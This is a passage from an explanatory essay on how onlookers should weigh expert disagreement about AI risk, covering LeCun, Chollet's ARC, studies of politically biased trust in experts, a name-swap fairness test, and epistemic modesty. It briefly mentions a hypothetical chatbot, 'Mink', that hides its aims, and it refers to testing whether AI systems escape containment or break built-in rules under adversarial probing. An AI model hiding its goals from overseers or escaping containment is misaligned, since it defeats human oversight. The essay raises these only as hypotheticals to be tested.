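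His main evidence is that no one has rebutted him. An earlier essay of his scored −13 on LessWrong and got no comments, and he says that if the argument were obviously flawed, someone would have refuted it by now. But busy people seldom answer long essays by strangers. Suppose experts write a detailed reply to 2% of sound essays and 4% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.98 divided by 0.96, or about 1.02, which barely favors the essay being sound. He also compares himself to an amateur astronomer who has spotted an asteroid while the professionals refuse to look. But an amateur astronomer can send coordinates that anyone with a telescope can check in an evening.

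His one sound point is that surveys of safety researchers probably undercount people who are certain that nothing can help, since they have little reason to join a field whose purpose is to help. That would happen whether or not they were correct. Their view is also public, since Yudkowsky and Soares put near-certain doom in the title of a widely reviewed book. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a treaty halting the work could prevent it, and the essay also ultimately gives humanity a slim chance if people act quickly.

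To his credit, the writer asked dozens of experts and organisations to prove him wrong, which few cranks do. Several strangers online told him to kill himself. That is abuse, but it isn't evidence for or against his argument. He closed the essay by asking ChatGPT to grade the safety community's conduct, and the response was largely in his favour. That grade is unreliable because ChatGPT had only his side of the dispute.

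### What a dissenter has to risk

Giving something up for a view is evidence that a person believes it. LeCun left a powerful job, partly because colleagues disliked what he was saying. Any financial sacrifice was brief, since his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026). Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun isn't a natural contrarian but is playing one. He now has the sort of vested interest that he warns people about in other chief executives. That interest also depends on only one of his opinions, that LLMs will stall. If they do, AMI becomes very valuable, but the company could succeed or fail without showing whether AI is dangerous.

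A specific prediction is a better test of a skeptic than a sacrifice, because it can fail. Suppose LeCun gives a 90% chance that sensible people will have abandoned today's kind of LLM by May 2028, and his opponents give it 5%. The likelihood ratio will be 18 to 1 in his favour if he is right and 9.5 to 1 against him if he is wrong. A skeptic takes no such risk by saying "the industry is a herd" or "they called me a heretic".

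François Chollet has come closest to what an onlooker should want from a skeptic. He argued that LLMs were good at problems resembling their training data and bad at learning new skills, and in 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to measure the difference. Language models did terribly on it for years, and in 2024 he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for beating it. That December OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called the result surprising and important, and then made harder puzzles. He gave other people a way to check his claims, and he publicly changed his mind about what the new systems could do.

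Danger skeptics have offered much less of this kind. LeCun could change that. He told the *Financial Times* that early versions of AMI's systems should be ready within about a year. If the company lets hostile outsiders try to make those systems break their built-in rules, and the outsiders can't, he will have better evidence for his calm than any prize or unpopularity could provide. Because early systems will be weak, a pass wouldn't settle what happens at human level, though a failure would be informative straight away.

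## Applying the same tests to both sides

LeCun's new systems may take years to settle his disagreement with Hinton, and until then onlookers have to judge both men's views with the tests they already have. People can easily apply those tests unfairly without noticing, for example by asking for the degrees of experts they dislike and the arguments of experts they like. Experiments on how people judge expertise suggest that this is common.

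### Trusting experts who agree with us

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, showed about 1,500 American adults a photograph and career summary of a fictional scientist. He had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read a passage in which he argued either that a risk was well established or that the evidence was unsettled. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns. The researchers then asked participants whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

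His career was the same in every version, but people judged his expertise differently depending on which passage they read. When he called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than the individualists to consider him one.

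It can be rational to think less of experts whose views seem wrong, as anyone would of an astronomer who said the Moon was hollow. But people who rate experts this way can't then use the ratings to support their own view, because they would be counting that view twice.

*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) tested how political agreement and credentials affect trust in a writer. The 1,776 participants read about someone who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The writer was either a doctor with long research experience or a mechanical engineer with little, and either supported abortion rights, opposed them or gave no view. Agreement with the writer affected trust more than twice as strongly as credentials did.

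| Author | View on abortion | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Same as the participant's | 5.05 |
| Doctor | Unknown | 4.92 |
| Doctor | Opposite to the participant's | 4.01 |
| Engineer | Unknown | 3.98 |

The bias was about equally strong on both sides. Participants also thought that an author who agreed with them had a more relevant education and had studied the subject for longer. Yet when the researchers had asked a separate group what makes someone an expert, political views ranked low. Güngör concludes, in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, that people still value expertise but look for experts who already agree with them.

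Other studies suggest the same conclusion, although this one did not exactly repeat Kahan's experiment. *Who is at risk of bias?* (2024) tested reactions to research on quotas for women. Readers found the researchers more trustworthy when the findings fit the readers' attitudes, and people prone to conspiracy theories were no more biased than anyone else. In *The (im-)moral scientist?* (2022), people's opinions on climate change, vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution predicted what they thought scientists believed.

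Expert labels still have some effect. In an experiment with 1,054 Americans, conservatives rated a claim about man-made climate change as more accurate when it came from a specific kind of scientist (Dolan, 2025, *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*). None of these studies concerned AI, and the bias may be weaker there because AI was less of a partisan issue than abortion or the climate.

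### Swapping the names

Trying to be fair does little to reduce bias. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) describes an experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it reduces murder. Participants told to be fair and impartial were as biased as those given no such instruction. The bias disappeared among others who were told to imagine that each study had reached the opposite result and ask what they would then think of its methods.

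An onlooker can do something similar with warners and skeptics:

1. Write the test as a question that names no side.
2. Decide what answer would count as good, mixed or poor before looking anything up.
3. Answer the question for both sides.
4. Swap the names. Imagine that the skeptics had done exactly what the warners did, and the reverse, and ask whether the grades would stay the same.
5. If a grade changes, either state the difference that justifies it, again without naming a side, or correct the grade.

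One test is whether people changed their conclusion or only their reasons when events went against them. Most warners have given up the idea of a sudden leap by one small team, but still think AI is dangerous. LeCun used to say that language models couldn't reason or plan, and now bases his case on the physical world. With the names removed, both sides dropped a claim that had fared badly and kept the conclusion, so it would be inconsistent to call the first change learning from experience and the second a retreat. Both sides should get the same grade unless predictions based on one side's new reasons have come true.

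### Three positions, one set of questions

The table below applies six such questions to the warners of 2005, the warners of 2026 and the danger skeptics of 2026. The grades are based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and readers may well disagree with some of them.

| Question | Warners, 2005 | Warners, 2026 | Danger skeptics, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials:** are the leading speakers trained in the field? | Poor: Yudkowsky had no degree, and Bostrom's doctorate was in philosophy | Good: Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Good: LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor |
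| **Track record:** have their forecasts about AI come true? | Mixed: hardly any had come due | Mixed: right that AI would matter, wrong about early dates and a lone project | Mixed: right about slow effects on jobs, wrong about what language models could learn |
| **Financial interest:** are they free of any gain from being believed? | Mixed: they needed donations, but there was little money in it | Mixed: some would lose from a slowdown, others live on grants | Mixed: some are professors with little at stake, others own AI companies |
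| **Independence:** did supporters reach the view separately? | Poor: most knew each other from the same mailing lists | Mixed: a close community, plus converts from outside it | Mixed: shared employers and training, but different arguments |
| **Response to criticism:** do they give up claims that fail? | Mixed: Yudkowsky dropped some old claims but kept his AI-box transcripts private | Mixed: new reasons, same conclusion | Mixed: new reasons, same conclusion |
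| **Testability:** could results within a few years count against them? | Poor: no system was capable enough to test | Good: experiments on trained systems bear on claims 4 and 5 | Mixed: people can test containment now, but not LeCun's unbuilt designs |

The two positions of 2026 differ only in the testability row, so it needs the most care. The warners don't deserve full marks for every claim, because good behaviour in tests would hardly reassure someone who expects an AI like Mink, the imaginary chatbot that hides its aims. The skeptics' grade would rise if, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor named a kind of escape that would change their minds.

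### Which rows decide the result

This rough calculation uses invented likelihood ratios of 2 for a good grade, 1 for a mixed grade and ½ for a poor grade, no matter who gets it. The product of a group's ratios shows how far its signs should move an onlooker towards its view. The warners of 2005 get ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. The warners of 2026 get 2 × 2, or 4, and the danger skeptics get 2.

The claim is again that advanced AI would pose a serious danger of catastrophe unless people took special precautions. An onlooker in 2005 who started by giving this claim a 5% chance of being true would have ended at about 0.7%. This is much lower than the 2012 result, mainly because by 2012 several serious academics had taken an interest and the warners had argued with their critics in public.

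In 2026 the two groups contradict each other, so someone who has heard both should divide the warners' factor of 4 by the skeptics' factor of 2. This doubles the odds, raising a probability of 5% to 9.5%.

| Change to the calculation | Warners, 2005 | Warners, 2026 | Danger skeptics, 2026 | Chance of danger after hearing both 2026 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 4 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Credentials count for 5 or 1/5 | 1/20 | 10 | 5 | 9.5% |
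| Testability left out | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| 2026 warners' track record raised to good | 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 2026 warners' independence lowered to poor | 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 5% |

Credentials, which people argue about so much, explain a large part of the difference between the warners of 2005 and those of 2026. They don't separate the two sides today, because both have them. The tests that matter now are testability, track record and independence, where the grades are easiest to dispute. Changing a single grade can move the answer from 9.5% to 5% or 17%, so anyone who wants to change one would do well to swap the two sides' names first and see whether the new grade still seems fair.

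Multiplying the rows assumes they are independent, which is doubtful, since people with good credentials are better placed to run tests.

### Citing experts when they agree

Double standards are common in public arguments about AI risk. They are easier to prove against a person than against a side, because two claims that seem to contradict each other often came from different people on the same side.

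In 2015 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, by a writer who had worked at Microsoft. He set aside the warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates because none of them was an AI researcher, and instead quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the fear confused intelligence with autonomy. In March 2023 the same blog published *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, in which another writer largely agreed with Pinker, a psychologist, that discussion of the danger was "unmoored from" real AI and several other subjects. By the 2015 post's standard, Pinker's opinion shouldn't have counted either, while the opinions of Russell and Bengio, both AI researchers who signed the call for a pause that month, should have.

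Etzioni contradicted himself more directly. In 2016 he complained that Bostrom's main evidence on when human-level AI would arrive was surveys of AI researchers, then tried to refute him with a survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 AAAI fellows he asked replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

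Etzioni had asked only about dates, but he took the answers to mean that the experts saw no threat. Russell, already a leading warner, had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained why the danger might be real, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation.

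In spring 2023 LeCun said it was a "simple fact" that people terrified of AGI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". This may have been true on average, since the industry researchers in Field's survey were less worried than the academics. But Bengio had just called for a pause and Hinton was leaving Google, and both had done as much as LeCun to build AI models. A rule that builders know best would have required him to take their change of mind seriously.

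Among the early warners, Yudkowsky is the clearest case. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argued that institutions often fail because nobody inside them gains by fixing the problem, and that an outsider can sometimes see this and be right to trust his own judgement. Its supplement, *Hero Licensing* (2017), is an imaginary conversation set in 2010, which he offered partly to show how these ideas applied to his work on AI. When experts ignored him, he considered it weak evidence that he was wrong.

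He and Soares now cite experts prominently. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, begins with Hinton's estimate of a more than 50% chance that AI kills everyone, and notes that two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning are alarmed. Three people are a very small sample, and the median estimate among LEAP's experts was a 5% chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2100.

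Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to check the arguments for themselves and treat the reasons for the experts' disagreement as an afterthought. That is consistent with the 2017 book. But they also argue that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field, and so fits their picture of companies building machines they don't understand. If disagreement supports that picture, agreement has to count against it, even agreement that there is nothing to worry about. The AAAI panel came close to that in 2009, and few warners took it as a sign that the field was mature.

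The early warners did not simply reject experts. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start anyway because they thought that work would take decades.

Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey had at most heard of the argument that capable systems would seek power. A warner who discounts the unworried researchers for that reason should also discount the worried ones who know the argument no better.

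### The case for modesty

People can avoid choosing experts to suit themselves by entirely ceasing to trust their own judgement of the question. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes the fullest case for this within effective altruism. Lewis worked on catastrophic biological risks at the time, so he had no objection to worrying about unusual disasters.

Lewis imagines two equally good judges of trees. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, since his opinion isn't more likely to be right just because it is his. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a layperson and a body of experts, whom Lewis compares to a sundial and an atomic clock. On this view, a layperson should believe the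 experts when they agree and not be confident of anything when they don't.

People usually reply that these experts are biased. Lewis responds by asking, "How are you better?" It is not enough for critics to show that economists predict badly unless they predict better themselves. If ideology misleads economists, it probably misleads amateurs too. Even if the experts have a bias that the critic lacks, they may still know more overall. And if one group of experts is hopeless, there may be another, such as clever people outside universities who have studied the subject, and they may not share the critic's confidence either.

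Lewis accepts that some dissenters do better than chance, but he thinks even they are wrong more often than they are right. Suppose dissenters are normally right 1 time in 100, and an unusually good one is right 20 times in 100. An onlooker should read the good one with interest but still expect each of his claims to be wrong. Lewis compares such people to venture capitalists, who make money from a few big wins among many failures. In the comments, he credits the rationalist community with "one big win (re. AI)" and little else.

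A commenter sympathetic to Yudkowsky thought the record of Yudkowsky's circle was very strong and therefore good evidence against modesty, while Lewis used the same record as evidence for modesty. They had not agreed on a list of predictions to score, and many of the examples were philosophical questions that nobody will settle soon.

*Inadequate Equilibria* contains the best-known attack on this view. Yudkowsky argues that a good reasoner uses all the evidence about his own reliability, including how he trained himself and how well he has done before. Under modesty, he would instead ignore most of that and count himself as one more person who thinks he is right. Yudkowsky also argues that a rule strict enough to stop every crackpot would stop people with good reasons too. He once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the defender answered, "Just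 no." Yudkowsky asks why nobody else may make an exception if the defender may.

Lewis doesn't make the exception. He is an atheist by his own reasoning but puts the chance that God exists at about 10%, because some very capable people are believers. He admits that it can be hard to tell which experts are relevant or how independent their opinions are. That is a serious weakness in the case of AI, where model builders, safety researchers and superforecasters all have some claim to be the relevant experts, and an onlooker who chooses among them can largely choose the answer.

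Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He spent about two months writing a script for a lesson on how to stop throwing good money after bad, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising a lesson and seeing what happened. The script failed, and he became much more reluctant to disagree with her. He also knew that readers might abuse the permission he was giving them, and he warned in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, that a sloppy person will decide that the experts are broken every time, which is "the same as being blind". Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a review of the book, makes nearly the same demand as "How are you better?", saying that people who claim to see what institutions have missed should have decent evidence that they are above average.

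Modesty makes it harder for the group to reach the right answer. If Adam moves to 60% and reports only that, the next person who averages everyone's opinions will count Beatrice's view more than once. A commenter described an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each combining their own look at the cow with the average guess so far. The more they defer to the average, the more slowly the group finds the right weight, although deferring usually improves each person's own guess.

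Lewis's solution is to keep two estimates, one from your own reasoning and one that allows for what everybody else thinks. Hinton does this. His figure above 50% on Yudkowsky and Soares's website is his personal assessment. He usually gives lower figures, such as the 20% within 20 years in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and has explained that they take account of people he knows who are less worried. The higher figure is the one to use when averaging experts' estimates, but it would be misleading to quote it as his considered estimate, because the lower one is his final opinion.

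The two-number solution settles much of the dispute. Modesty is the better guide to the number a person finally acts on, and it would not have stopped anyone from investigating AI risk in 2005, because even a 1% chance of a worldwide catastrophe can justify research. Modesty also counts equally against both extremes. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Each knows that many equally qualified people disagree, and neither has shown that his judgment is enough better than theirs to justify such a number.

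The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who co-authored the experiment on abortion, defends a milder rule. According to the review of *Knowing Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that people should become less confident when experts conflict, unless they have a special reason to think the experts on their own side are right. Amateurs usually lack such a reason, and it is fairly easy to find evidence that they judge these disputes poorly.

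### Differences that may be fair

Sometimes swapping the names changes the verdict for a good reason. People put up with smoke alarms that go off over burnt toast because a missed fire can kill. Similarly, they can reasonably take precautions against a danger they think unlikely if ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than heeding a false one. The difference in harm justifies acting at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

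Precautions can also cause deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a slowdown that caused a million deaths by delaying new medicines would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Nobody knows whether any proposed slowdown would do that. Warners misuse this argument when they raise the stakes until the probability no longer matters, as in Pascal's mugging, and skeptics misuse it when they treat the delayed cures as certain and the deaths from AI as speculation.

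It is harder to settle who bears the burden of proof. In ordinary argument, people who make a surprising claim have to support it. In medicine and aviation, companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Skeptics prefer the first rule and warners prefer the second. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists growing ever larger bombs without understanding how they work, while two thirds of the most eminent warn of radiation and the others laugh. Stopping would plainly be sensible there, but everyone already knows that bombs are dangerous, whereas skeptics deny that AI is.

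A fairer rule is that the more others could lose by accepting a proposal, the stronger the case for it should be. Someone who wants a worldwide ban needs a strong case, as does a company that wants to run a system able to break into strangers' computers, while someone who asks for a modest research budget has much less to prove. Both sides abuse the burden of proof when they demand certainty from their opponents, since nobody can prove that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't.

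The best reason for treating 2005 and 2026 differently is that the evidence has changed. In 2005 most of the experts had not examined the warners' arguments, and there were no capable systems to study. By 2023 some had examined both. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he had recently changed his mind about how well these systems could reason. A warner can therefore consistently dismiss the experts' indifference in 2005 and cite Hinton now. A skeptic who trusted the experts in 2015 can also consistently discount the heads of AI companies now, because those executives have since acquired products to sell.

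New evidence is an easy excuse for switching rules, because some has always appeared by the time someone wants to switch. The excuse is more believable when the person can say what changed, explain why it matters whichever side it helps, and say what would have moved them the other way. Matthews comes close to this standard, because he names the rules that misled him and limits how far his new trust extends. A skeptic who discounts Hinton because he has left the industry, but trusts LeCun's judgement after LeCun left Meta, still needs to explain why the two cases differ.
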